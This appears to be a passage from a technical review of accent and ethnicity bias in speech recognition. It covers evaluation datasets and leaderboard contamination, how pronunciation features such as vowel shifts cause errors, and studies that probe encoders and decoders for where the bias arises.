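Volunteers record Common Voice sentences on their own equipment and can choose to describe their accent. Researchers who need accent labels use subsets such as CommonAccent, which is drawn from the labelled recordings. Mainstream US English is by far the most common accent, so a low WER over the whole English test set is weak evidence of accuracy on other accents. Some developers average over every language in Common Voice, as Meta did for its multilingual recogniser MMS, which gives each English accent even less weight in the result.

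OpenSLR83 covers Irish, Scottish, Welsh, Northern, Midlands and Southern English. Metzger and colleagues took 50 recordings by women and 50 by men for each region except Ireland, where they took only 50 by men because the dataset has no Irish women. Any gap they find between Irish and Southern speakers may therefore be partly due to gender.

Participants in Fair-Speech made up their own commands in response to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends, instead of reading from a script. Veliche and colleagues chose this method because readers pause in unnatural places and may mispronounce names they do not know. However, the wording also differs between groups as a result, and a request for a little-known singer is harder to recognise than a request for the time.

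Fair-Speech records ethnicity, first language, age, gender and income, but not accent. A Black speaker from Atlanta and one from Seattle may sound quite different but still belong to the same group. The dataset's results therefore show gaps between ethnic groups, and accent is only one possible cause.

### Conversation

CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, supplied the Black speakers for the 2020 study that made racial gaps in speech recognition widely known. It contains long, natural interviews, but no comparable interviews with other ethnic groups, so researchers measuring a gap have to take the other speakers from elsewhere, as the 2020 study did with interviews from California. Differences in microphones, rooms and interviewers can then be mistaken for differences in accent. Scott and colleagues note that CORAAL's audio quality varies, and that later research identified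 it as a confounding factor in such comparisons. Dialect grammar can also affect the results.

EdAcc is closer to everyday talk because it records friends chatting on video calls. The best model in its first tests, trained on 680,000 hours of data, had an average WER of 19.7%, compared with 2.7% on clean recordings of Americans reading aloud. Accent accounts for only part of this 17-point difference. Friends interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and talk over poor connections, all of which would raise WER for Americans too. Comparisons between accents within EdAcc are more informative, and they show that all the models did worse on Jamaican, Indonesian, Nigerian and Kenyan English.

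Several other collections concentrate on African accents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) lists AfriSpeech-200, which has about 200 hours of read speech in more than 100 accents, and smaller sets of conversations, parliamentary debates, medical consultations in Nigeria, and sentences full of names. AfriSpeech-200 contains a lot of clinical language. A recogniser that was not trained on a drug's name is likely to misspell it whatever the speaker's accent, so comparing error rates on AfriSpeech-200 and general American speech would mix the effects of accent and vocabulary.

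### What an accent label covers

Earnings-22, a collection of companies' calls with investors, groups recordings by the country associated with the company rather than with the speaker, so an American executive of a Brazilian firm would count as Brazilian. Beck and colleagues consider this too weak a basis for conclusions about particular accents.

First language is a better guide to accent, but still a coarse one. Spanish speakers from Madrid and Mexico City pronounce English differently, and so do people who started learning it at five and at twenty-five. In the part of the Speech Accent Archive that Metzger and colleagues used, speakers had begun learning English at an average age of 10.5, with a standard deviation of 8.5 years. Self-described accents are also imprecise, since "British" may mean Glasgow to one volunteer and London to another.

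Wrong accent labels usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose the true WER is 20% for one accent and 10% for another. If a fifth of the speakers labeled with the first accent actually have the second, the measured WER for the first group falls to 18%, and the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

The AppTek corpus has unusually careful accent labels. Speakers named their own accent, and reviewers checked it against sample recordings. Speakers also had to come from the region and have at least one earlier generation of family there. But the labels still refer to places, and accents can vary within a place. Most of the South African speakers have Zulu as their first language and few speak Afrikaans, so the "South African" score mainly describes one of the country's many ways of speaking English.

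### Fourteen accents in customer-service calls

AppTek, a speech technology company, commissioned its corpus solely for testing. Pairs of speakers agreed on a situation, such as a billing problem, and then improvised a call of 5 to 15 minutes as agent and customer. Each accent has 10 to 16 speakers. Professional transcribers worked without automatic drafts, which might have biased the reference transcripts towards one recogniser's mistakes. A later automatic check flagged the 10% of segments that looked most doubtful, and reviewers found minor problems in about 40% of those.

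Beck and colleagues tested twelve open models. The table shows the average WER of all twelve and the individual WERs of the most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, and the older Whisper large-v3.

| Accent | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% | 8.1% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Southern US | 8.8% | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Irish | 9.4% | 6.6% | 13.0% |
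| Canadian | 9.9% | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% | 16.6% |
| South African | 11.9% | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Welsh | 12.1% | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| Mexican | 12.2% | 9.3% | 18.4% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% | 17.3% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% | 20.1% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% | 18.0% |

Even the best model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, makes 2.4 times as many errors for Scottish speakers as for Australians, an absolute difference of 6.4 points. For five of the twelve models, the absolute gap between the accents with the lowest and highest error rates exceeds 10 points.

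Australian speakers had the lowest WER with every model, lower even than speakers of General American, although training data for English recognisers is mostly American. Canadian speakers had about 40% more errors than speakers of General American, although the two accents are very similar. Pronunciation is unlikely to explain either result. The ten Australians may have spoken more clearly, used better microphones or chosen easier topics than the ten Canadians. These rankings were the same for all twelve models, but every model transcribed the same people, so the consistency does not make the sample larger. Differences of two or three points between accents in this table are therefore weak evidence about the accents.

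Age and gender also vary between the groups. All eleven Chinese speakers are under about 30, while none of the Southern US speakers are. Nine of the ten speakers of African American Vernacular English are women, whereas men supplied most of the Black speakers' recordings in Fair-Speech, where men had higher error rates. This may partly explain why the two test sets give such different results for the same model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B. In Fair-Speech, Ginjala and colleagues found three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. In the AppTek calls, speakers of African American Vernacular English had 1.4 times as many errors as speakers of General American. The test sets also differ in their tasks and in how they define the groups, but either ratio alone would make the size of the gap seem more settled than it is.

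The results for Indian speakers vary most between models. WER was 9.4% with Microsoft's Phi-4 and 33.0% with Whisper large-v2, while Whisper large-v3 did better on Indian speakers than on all but two other groups. The way the recordings were cut into pieces probably contributed to the 33.0%, because Whisper is very sensitive to this. Averaged over all accents, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 16.0% when a program called Silero cut the calls at pauses, as in the results above, and 48.4% when they were cut every 30 seconds. For Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the averages under five ways of cutting ranged only from 7.4% to 8.3%. If people in one group pause differently, cuts in the wrong place can cause errors that look like an accent problem.

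Beck and colleagues argue from two NVIDIA models that a better average does not bring a smaller relative gap. Parakeet v3 has a lower average WER than Canary-1B v2 (9.2% against 11.2%) but a wider relative gap. The paper reports the gaps as 48% for Parakeet and 26% for Canary, although its own WERs imply 148% and 126%. Across all twelve models, however, those with a lower average WER also tend to have a lower max/min ratio, with a correlation of about 0.7, or 0.5 without Whisper large-v2. Twelve models and one test set cannot establish a general rule, but these results give more support to the view that a better average does come with a smaller relative gap.

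### Four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest

Because callers choose their own words, the AppTek results cannot show which pronunciations lead to errors. Scott and colleagues designed a much more controlled test using part of the Pacific Northwest English corpus from Washington State. Sixteen L1 speakers, two men and two women from each of four groups, read words from a list in the phrase "write ___ today". The groups were African American, white, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people of the region. The phrase gives almost no clue to the missing word, so the recogniser has to rely on the sound.

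The researchers ran about four hours of these recordings through four commercial systems in 2022, so the figures describe an earlier generation of products.

| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

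White speakers had the lowest average WER and ChicanX speakers the highest, though IBM's system had equal WERs for African American and white speakers. These percentages may understate the problem, because two of the three words in each phrase, "write" and "today", never change. If a system always recognized those two words, a WER of 24% would mean it missed 72% of the words from the list.

Everyone read the same words, so grammar and vocabulary cannot explain the gaps. The likely cause is pronunciation, along with reading style and chance differences from having four speakers per group.

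Scott and colleagues devised a phonetic error rate to trace the errors to particular sounds. Linguists had already transcribed how each speaker pronounced each word. The researchers looked up each word the system wrote in a pronunciation dictionary adapted to the region, then counted the phonemes that differed from the linguists' transcription. If a speaker pronounces "pen" as "pin" and the system writes "pin", this counts as a word error but not a phonetic error. The measure assumes that the system's spelling shows which sounds it detected, and Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the inner workings of modern recognisers are too opaque to confirm this.

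The phonetic error rate was 42% to 54% lower than WER, depending on the system. A wrong word nearly always shares some sounds with the right one, so a score that counts phonemes would be lower than WER whatever the cause of the errors. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the systems' handling of sounds, and not their language models, causes most of the bias, though Scott and colleagues take it as confirmation.

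They also checked whether errors coincided with particular pronunciation features, and highlighted two vowel patterns. The first is keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct, which can lead a system to write "cot" for "caught". With Google's system, this feature coincided with five errors for African American speakers and one for white speakers. No Yakama speaker made the distinction. The second is pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike, which coincided with four errors for African American speakers and one for white speakers with both Apple's and Google's systems. Simplified consonant groups, as in "neck" for "next", mattered most for Yakama speakers, coinciding with seven to nine errors per system.

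These counts are far too small to explain the gaps. Only 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made for African American speakers coincided with any of the three features, and the share was below 1% for every group and system. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the feature counts refer to three African American and five Yakama speakers instead of four of each. The examples show plausible ways an accent could cause an error, but most errors remain unexplained.

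### Public test data and the Open ASR Leaderboard

Most of these collections are free to download, and many developers do not disclose their training data, so a model may have been trained on the test recordings, their transcripts or close copies of either. This contamination can widen or narrow the measured gap between accents. Training on American test data lowers WER for Americans and widens the gap. Training on L2-ARCTIC could make a model look fair to six groups of learners without improving recognition for other speakers. When all speakers in a collection read the same text, a model trained on some of them has also learned the sentences that the others read.

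Developers seldom test on varied accents. Metzger and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten model families and counted 61 evaluations on English test sets, of which only 12 used data collected with accent diversity in mind. Four families, including Meta's MMS and SeamlessM4T, had no such evaluations.

The Open ASR Leaderboard's public test sets include some accented speech. Most speakers in its meeting recordings are L2 speakers, for instance, and its test of long recordings includes CORAAL. But its standard rankings give one WER for all speakers in each test set. Srivastav and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that models were trained on the test data. They use several test sets so that a suspiciously good score on one stands out, and at least one in each track has a licence that forbids commercial use, though this deters only companies that respect the licence.

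Commissioning new recordings, as AppTek did, protects against contamination only until the recordings are released. AppTek's corpus is now public, so the training data of models trained after its release may include it.

Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (May 2026) announced eleven private test sets from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. They contain about 30 hours of American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian English. More than half of that is American, and the Australian and Canadian sets have about an hour and a half each. Models receive one average score for American accents and another for the others. Hugging Face withholds the score for each set so that developers cannot tune a model to a particular accent or supplier. The secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also hides from users how well a model recognises a particular accent,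 such as Indian English.

The two averages are not directly comparable either. Three of the five American sets are conversations, but only two of the six others are, and conversation is usually harder to recognise than reading. A model with a WER of 4% on read speech and 10% on conversation, whatever the accent, would score 7.6% on the American average and 6.0% on the other, and so appear to recognise non-American accents better. If the same model made a quarter more errors on every non-American accent, it would score 7.6% and 7.5%, and so appear to recognise both groups about equally well.

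Both companies also sell training data to developers of speech recognition. Hugging Face has asked them not to supply these recordings to clients, but a model trained on similar material from the same company could still have an advantage. The leaderboard's default ranking therefore excludes the private sets, although users can choose to include them.

None of the five accents is African. The leaderboard added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November 2026, according to *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026), which Bezzam wrote with staff of the company Liva AI. Nigerian English was among the varieties that recognisers handled worst in EdAcc, so an average based only on Australian, British, Canadian and Indian speakers probably overstated how well models handle accents from outside the United States.

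## How pronunciation differences become recognition errors

A recogniser learns from its training data which sounds can count as each vowel or consonant. If someone with a different accent pronounces one vowel the way the training speakers pronounce another, the recogniser is likely to identify the wrong vowel and often writes the wrong word.

### From a shifted vowel to a wrong word

Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the resonant frequencies of the mouth and throat. The lowest formant, F1, falls as the tongue rises. Suppose that F1 in the training data averages 600 hertz for the vowel in "pen" and 430 hertz for the vowel in "pin", and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 hertz. A speaker whose "pen" sounds much like "pin" produces a vowel at 480 hertz. (These figures are invented, and real systems use many more measurements.) A simple recogniser picks the word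 w with the highest value of

p(x | w) × P(w | context)

The first factor is the probability of the sound x if the word is w. The second is the probability of the word given the words around it. At 480 hertz, the sound favours "pin" by about 5 to 1, whereas at 600 hertz it would favour "pen" by 55 to 1. After "I wrote it with a", the context might favour "pen" by 100 to 1, which outweighs the 5 to 1 for "pin" at 480 hertz, so the system writes "pen". After "can you pass me the", both words are plausible, so the system writes "pin". The same pronunciation can therefore cause an error in one sentence but not in another.

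Older recognisers worked much like this, with a set of bell curves for each speech sound. A neural encoder instead learns to represent sounds in whatever way helps the model produce the right text, and it uses the neighbouring sounds as context. But it still learns the differences between vowels from the people in its training data.

If this account is right, errors should depend on how far a speaker's vowels are from the expected ones. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, found signs of this in interviews from the north-east of England. They used Rev AI, a commercial system that was the most accurate of four recognisers they compared on a sample of the recordings. It had a WER of 32%. They classified more than 3,000 of its errors by hand. Most came from pronunciation, especially vowel quality and glottalisation,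 in which a catch in the throat replaces or accompanies a consonant such as the t in "butter". Local words and grammar caused the rest. They also measured selected vowels acoustically and found that misrecognition depended on fine differences in how people pronounced a vowel, as well as on whether they used the local form.

Serditova and Tang counted only errors that they could attribute to the local dialect, and left out those caused by noise or overlapping speech. Pronunciation accounts for most of these dialect errors, but it may account for a much smaller share of all errors. A similar limit applies to Scott and colleagues' tests of commercial systems in Washington State, where very few errors coincided with the vowel features. In a manual check of 200 errors, about 85% of those classed as phonetic showed the expected pattern in the spectrogram, such as "caught" becoming "cot", which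 supports the classification.

### The Southern Vowel Shift in Appalachia

An accent can also shift several vowels at once. In the Southern Vowel Shift, found across much of the southern United States, "fist" sounds to outsiders like "feest", and "feast" like "faced". The vowel in "ride" loses its glide and becomes a single long vowel, roughly "rahd". In Appalachia, this also happens before voiceless consonants (those made without vibrating the vocal cords), as in "right". Reed (2014), in *Inter and Intragenerational ai monophthongization indexicality and Southern Appalachian Identity*, explains that this feature sets the region apart from other areas of the South, so training data from those areas would probably contain few examples of it.

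In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) measured how such vowels affect a recogniser. They recruited speakers from eastern Tennessee, which is in southern Appalachia, and a comparison group from central Pennsylvania, which is outside it. Everyone read a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech research, so the wording was the same for both groups. The recogniser was DARLA, which Dartmouth College built for linguists. It is an older type of recogniser that models each sound with bell curves.

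The researchers compared the vowels in the text with the vowels that DARLA recognised. The error rate was higher for the Tennessee speakers. The researchers examined each pair of intended and recognised vowels and attributed 50.2% of the errors in the Tennessee recordings to the Southern Vowel Shift.

That figure is a share of the Tennessee speakers' errors, not of the gap between the two groups. Recognisers confuse neighbouring vowels in every accent, so some of the errors that fit the shift would have happened without it. But a misread vowel can also cause errors in the words around it, and those errors would not resemble the shift. The study shows that the errors follow the accent's pattern, but half is only a rough estimate of how much the accent contributes.

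DARLA is also much less accurate than current recognisers. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, an earlier study of speakers from the Appalachian region, used the same tool and found a WER of 59.5% for Southern speakers and 47.2% for speakers of Midland American English. A newer recogniser trained on far more data may have had many more Southern vowels in its training set. The Linguistic Society of America's *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), the announcement of a December 2026 webinar on the research, mentions that the errors seemed to persist in a spot-check of a newer end-to-end system, though a spot-check cannot establish how often they do.

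For the webinar, Lai also analysed interviews with the speakers. Some described adjusting or suppressing their accent, but the recogniser's errors on their speech were still largely tied to vowel shifts. Lai suggests that people can change the words and features they notice but have little conscious control over vowel shifts. The analysis is exploratory, but if it holds up, asking people to "speak properly" to a machine will not remove these errors. *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* found that speaking more slowly did not consistently improve recognition by Google's speech-to-text system for speakers of marginalised accents, although it did for other speakers.

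### Consonants, rhythm and the first language

Few recognition errors are swaps between similar-sounding words, such as "pin" for "pen". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) examined words affected by two common features, simplified consonant groups ("nex" for "next") and "-in" for "-ing". Without a separate language model, the recogniser got 12,734 of these words wrong and wrote a similar-sounding word in 7.9% of those cases. With a language model, it got 8,283 wrong and wrote a similar-sounding word in 3.3% of those cases.

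The language model removed 72% of the similar-sounding errors and 32% of the others, as expected if context helps most when the sound is almost right. The other errors may also come from pronunciation, because a recogniser that misses one consonant may divide the following sounds into the wrong words. But such an error can't be traced to a particular sound just by comparing the recogniser's output with the reference transcript.

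The evidence on rhythm is mixed. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022) found that neither the proportion of speaking time taken up by vowels nor the variation in vowel length reliably predicted DARLA's errors. However, Serditova and Tang cite a 2023 study by Lai and Holliday that found a higher WER for speakers of African American Vernacular English when their vowel lengths varied more. Rhythm may therefore matter only for some accents or systems. The 2022 paper also found that DARLA made fewer errors for speakers whose vowels were further apart acoustically, particularly in the Midland group, although one of the three measures of this spacing showed no clear link.

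*Back to Basics* (2026) notes that L2 speakers may stress different syllables as well as carrying over sounds from their first language. English weakens the vowels in unstressed syllables, so the noun "record" and the verb "record" differ in their vowels as well as their stress. A speaker who stresses the wrong syllable may therefore change both vowels. Added sounds can also cause errors. If a Brazilian speaker says "istop" for "stop", a recogniser could treat the added vowel as the start of an extra word and write "is top", which counts as a substitution and an insertion.

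### Accent directions in an encoder

All of these studies infer the cause of an error from the recogniser's output. *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) instead looks inside the encoder of Wav2Vec2-base, a small version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on audiobooks. It tests the model on 1,000 Common Voice recordings, 200 for each of five accent labels: African, Bermudian, Indian, Malaysian and US.

The encoder has 12 layers, and each layer represents every moment of a recording as 768 numbers. Parekh averaged these numbers over time to get one list per recording, then trained a linear classifier to predict the accent from the list. The classifier shows which directions, or weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, best separate the accents, and these directions form an "accent subspace". Parekh compared layers 2 to 6 and subspaces of 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, and chose layer 3 with 8 dimensions. A classifier using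 only those 8 dimensions identified the accent correctly 96.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Accent was easy to detect at an early stage, and Parekh reports that it became harder to detect in deeper layers. Despite the classifier's accuracy, the subspace was not very stable. Subspaces learned separately from two halves of the data differed by an angle of about 48 degrees, where 0 means identical and 90 means unrelated. Parekh also did not control for recording equipment, which may differ between volunteers with different accents, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise microphones.

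Recordings with a larger component in the accent subspace tended to have a higher WER, but the correlation was only 0.26, so this measure accounts for about 7% of the variance in WER between recordings (0.26² = 0.068). Even that relationship may not be causal. WER was 14.0% for US speakers and 34.9% for Indian speakers, so anything else that differs between the groups, such as a difference in microphones, could also correlate with WER.

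Parekh therefore intervened in two ways. The first was to add faint noise to the recordings, computed to make recognition as bad as possible. In one version, the computation also favoured noise that moved the encoder's representation along the accent directions, and in another, along eight random directions. The table shows the WER for each accent.

| Accent | Original audio | Noise along random directions | Noise along accent directions |
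|---|---|---|---|
| US | 14.0% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| African | 19.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Bermudian | 25.3% | 39.2% | 38.9% |
| Malaysian | 30.7% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| Indian | 34.9% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Average | 24.8% | 34.6% | 34.8% |

Noise aimed along the accent directions did almost no more damage than noise in random directions. The WER gap between the best and worst accents was 25.9 points with accent-directed noise and 26.6 with random-directed noise. (Parekh gives 25.3 for the random directions, but that is the gap between US and Indian speakers, and WER was higher for Malaysian speakers.) Parekh puts more weight on the correlation between how far the noise moved a recording and how much its WER rose, which was 0.32 along the accent directions and 0.15 along the random ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the two correlations account for only about 10% and 2% of the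 variance.

The second intervention was to weaken the accent information while the model was running:

e′ = e − α U Uᵀ e

Here e is the encoder's representation, U is a matrix whose columns are the eight accent directions, and U Uᵀ e is the part of e in the accent subspace. Parekh set α to 0.5, which halves that part. If accent information were separate from the information needed to recognise words, weakening it should not have harmed recognition and might have narrowed the gap.

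On the noisy recordings, Parekh reports that the gap widened slightly, from 25.3 to 26.2 points. The starting figure does not match the 25.9 points for accent-directed noise, but the change is less than a point either way. Recognition worsened most for the accents with the highest WERs. Parekh's explanation is that the same directions help to separate both accents and speech sounds. This fits the example of "pen" and "pin", where a lower F1 can indicate either a different accent or a different vowel, so an encoder that discarded F1 to hide the accent would also lose information about the vowel.

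The experiment is a weak test of that idea. After the intervention, a classifier could still identify the accent 93.1% of the time, down from 97.3%, so most of the accent information remained. Later layers had also never received representations altered in this way, which could have caused errors by itself. Parekh showed only that a simple subtraction in one layer of one small model did not make the model fairer.

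### Differences from the first layer onwards

Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, examined more models and measured recognition at every layer. They used seven self-supervised encoders from the WavLM, BEST-RQ and wav2vec 2.0 families, each with 100 or 300 million parameters. One was trained on 53 languages and another only on French. For comparison, they added the encoder of Whisper medium, which was trained on transcribed speech.

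They froze the encoder and trained a probe at each layer. Each probe is a single linear layer that turns the encoder's representations into text, so it can do little more than read out what the encoder already provides. The recordings came from Fair-Speech and from voice commands that the loudspeaker company Sonos collected from 1,038 speakers, with labels for L1 and L2 speakers, age, gender and US regional dialect. They repeated each experiment five times and measured bias as the average distance, in percentage points, between each group's WER and the overall WER.

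L2 speakers and children had a higher WER than average from the first layer, while gender made little difference. As the overall WER fell from layer to layer, the bias grew, and the best layers for recognition had nearly the largest bias. The pattern was the opposite when the probe had to identify the speaker instead of the words, and the best layers for this task worked almost equally well for every group. These encoders can therefore represent a person's voice in detail and still provide less usable information about that person's words.

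It is not very surprising that the bias grows across the layers, because recognition in the early layers is so poor for everyone that there is little room for an absolute gap. This same "low-accuracy parity" makes weak recognisers seem fair. As recognition improves for most speakers, any group that improves more slowly falls behind the average. The small differences in the first layer are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence that the problem begins early.

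Herron and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders for recognition on English recordings from Common Voice. Overall WER fell, particularly in the later layers, but the bias hardly changed. They also tried domain-enhancing and adversarial training, which trains the encoder to keep speaker information in a middle layer and remove it in a later one, but the bias stayed about the same. They conclude that pretraining establishes the bias and that it is hard to remove by fine-tuning. However, mainstream US accents dominate English Common Voice, so the experiment is weak evidence about fine-tuning on the accents that a model handles badly.

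One result also casts doubt on the idea that pretraining is the cause. The encoder pretrained only on French showed the same pattern of bias against L2 English speakers as the encoders pretrained on English, and it could not have learned a preference for L1 English speakers from French recordings. The probes may have introduced the bias, because they were trained on English recordings from Fair-Speech, where most speakers are L1, and a linear layer trained on all speakers will mostly fit the majority. Herron and colleagues consider this unlikely and favour the explanation that some groups' speech is inherently harder to model.

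### Whether some accents are simply harder

An accent could be harder for any listener, human or machine, if it merged sounds that other accents keep distinct. When speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, for example, the listener has to rely on context. But many accents lose one distinction and keep another. Scott and colleagues found that errors for African American speakers also coincided with pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently, which gives a listener more information than merging them, though the counts were tiny. A mismatch with the training data can explain such errors, but inherent difficulty cannot. Much of the Southern Vowel Shift also moves vowels without merging them, so a listener who is used to it should have little trouble.

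If an accent is inherently hard to understand, people should struggle with it too. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch-speaking listeners on recordings of Dutch children, older Dutch adults and speakers of Flemish. Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium, differs from the Dutch of the Netherlands in accent and in some words and grammar. The recognisers made about as many errors as the listeners, and fewer in some cases. Google Telephony, a commercial system for phone calls, was the most accurate. Regional accent, the speaker's age and the length of the recording led to slight differences between listeners and recognisers.

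The Flemish part of the work, described in Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, a student poster from Delft University of Technology, used only 40 recordings, ten from each of four regions, by teenagers and people over 65. Dutch listeners could play each recording twice before typing what they heard. Google Telephony and a Conformer model both had a lower WER than the listeners. The listeners made more spelling mistakes and guessed from context, while the recognisers more often wrote unrelated words. Listeners and recognisers both had trouble with pairs such as "het" and "'t", a full and a shortened form of the same word. Some of the human "errors" were therefore matters of spelling, and the listeners may have understood more than their WER reflects. The part on children, described in *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, also used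 40 recordings, with 20 listeners. Huisman and colleagues found that the choice of recordings affected the comparison between people and machines.

This comparison cannot separate an inherently difficult accent from an unfamiliar one. The listeners had spoken Dutch all their lives and did no better than the recognisers, but they came from the Netherlands and had mostly heard the Dutch spoken there. Their difficulty with Flemish may come from lack of exposure, just as a recogniser's may. Listeners from Ghent or Antwerp would probably make far fewer errors on the same recordings. The result does count against the view that recognisers are uniquely bad at unfamiliar accents.

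A larger study of Dutch suggests that the answer differs between L1 and L2 speakers. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine company systems and three models of their own on speakers from the Netherlands and Flanders. For most of the twelve, language proficiency and severe speech impairment affected performance more than regional accent, age or gender did. Zhang and colleagues infer that ordinary training data already cover regional variation well. They trained their own models, for instance, on 425 hours of speech from the Netherlands and 266 from Flanders.

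The L2 adults in that study were mostly beginners, and none was above the intermediate level B1 on the European scale. Beginners hesitate, restart sentences and misread words, which can make their speech hard for any listener to transcribe, so accent and missing training data cannot fully explain their higher WER. By contrast, people who grew up with the same regional L1 accent understand one another without effort. To measure how much difficulty remains without unfamiliarity, researchers would need to have Flemish and Dutch listeners transcribe both varieties, and compare their transcripts with those of recognisers trained on equal amounts of each.

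## How the decoder and audio compression change accent errors

When an accent makes a word ambiguous, the transcript depends on how the decoder weighs the audio against the text it expects. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, express the balance as

p(Y | Z) ∝ p(Z | Y) × p(Y)

Y is a possible transcript, and Z is the representation of the audio that reaches the decoder. This is the rule used to choose between "pen" and "pin", applied to a whole transcript. Modern decoders learn one combined probability instead of multiplying two separate ones, but the trade-off is the same.

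### When expectations help and when they mislead

In the earlier example, the words "I wrote it with a" made "pen" 100 times as likely as "pin", which was enough to correct a shifted vowel. The same context can cause an error when someone really did write with a pin. Even if they say "pin" with exactly the vowel the recogniser learned for it, and the sound favours "pin" by 55 to 1, the context outweighs the sound and the system writes "pen".

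When the audio doesn't clearly distinguish between candidate words, the output depends more on which text the decoder scores as likely. Accents that are rare in the training data can make the candidates harder to distinguish, as can noise or missing audio. *Back to Basics* describes the risk for voice assistants when a recording stops too early. A decoder trained on complete sentences may add words to finish the sentence, which could turn "delete" into "delete all".

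In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) studied automatic transcripts of thirteen men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions that sounded like the words spoken, and they often affected verbs and names, so a reader could easily miss them.

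Fluent inventions are much rarer, at least in systems with little knowledge of language. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a CTC model and a transducer on about 10,000 recordings, 1,000 of them accented and most of the others degraded. An automatic check flagged 301 transcripts that differed sharply from the reference, but an LLM judge classed only nine of these as fluent inventions, such as "look like a diamond sword" for "look like a dinosaur". The researchers also disabled parts of the models. Without the last encoder layer, the models mostly wrote garbled text or repeated themselves, and the judge found no fluent inventions in the 354 outputs it classified. Losing the connection to the audio is therefore not enough to produce a convincing false sentence.

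Xie and colleagues counted a Chinese transcript as hallucinated if it was more than 50% longer than the reference and had nothing in common with it. All eight models they compared hallucinated more on dialects than on Mandarin. For Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the rates were 0.120% on dialects and 0.018% on Mandarin. Pronunciation may not be the cause, because the dialects also differ from Mandarin in wording and the recordings come from different collections.

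### Nine recognisers and three kinds of decoder

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether an LLM decoder's knowledge of standard written English disadvantages people whose speech differs from it. They ran nine models on about 43,000 recordings, roughly 16,400 from Common Voice and 26,500 from Fair-Speech. The models were one CTC model, three sizes of Whisper and five models with LLM decoders. They compared speakers by accent, ethnicity, gender, age and first language, and their main fairness measure was the ratio of the highest group WER to the lowest.

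In the table, the accent ratio covers six groups in Common Voice, and the ethnicity ratio covers seven groups in Fair-Speech. The Indian/US column compares only the two largest accent groups, using the WERs that Ginjala and colleagues report.

| Model | Decoder | Accent ratio | Indian/US ratio | Ethnicity ratio | WER for Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 2.13 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 41.6% |
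| Whisper small | Encoder-decoder | 3.23 | 1.53 | 4.04 | 18.6% |
| Whisper medium | Encoder-decoder | 3.15 | 1.50 | 3.28 | 12.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 5.34 | 2.55 | 3.13 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | LLM | 2.72 | 1.47 | 3.68 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM | 1.82 | 1.35 | 3.03 | 8.5% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | LLM | 2.00 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 11.7% |
| Granite Speech 2B | LLM | 3.30 | 1.24 | 2.53 | 13.4% |
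| Granite Speech 8B | LLM | 3.74 | 1.21 | 2.28 | 12.1% |

Indian and African accents had the highest error rates with every model. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest accent ratio and Whisper large-v3 the highest. However, only 2,333 of the Common Voice recordings had a usable accent label, including 51 from African speakers, 98 from Australians and 99 from Canadians. For every model, the highest or lowest WER comes from these small groups, so a few unusual recordings can change the ratio considerably.

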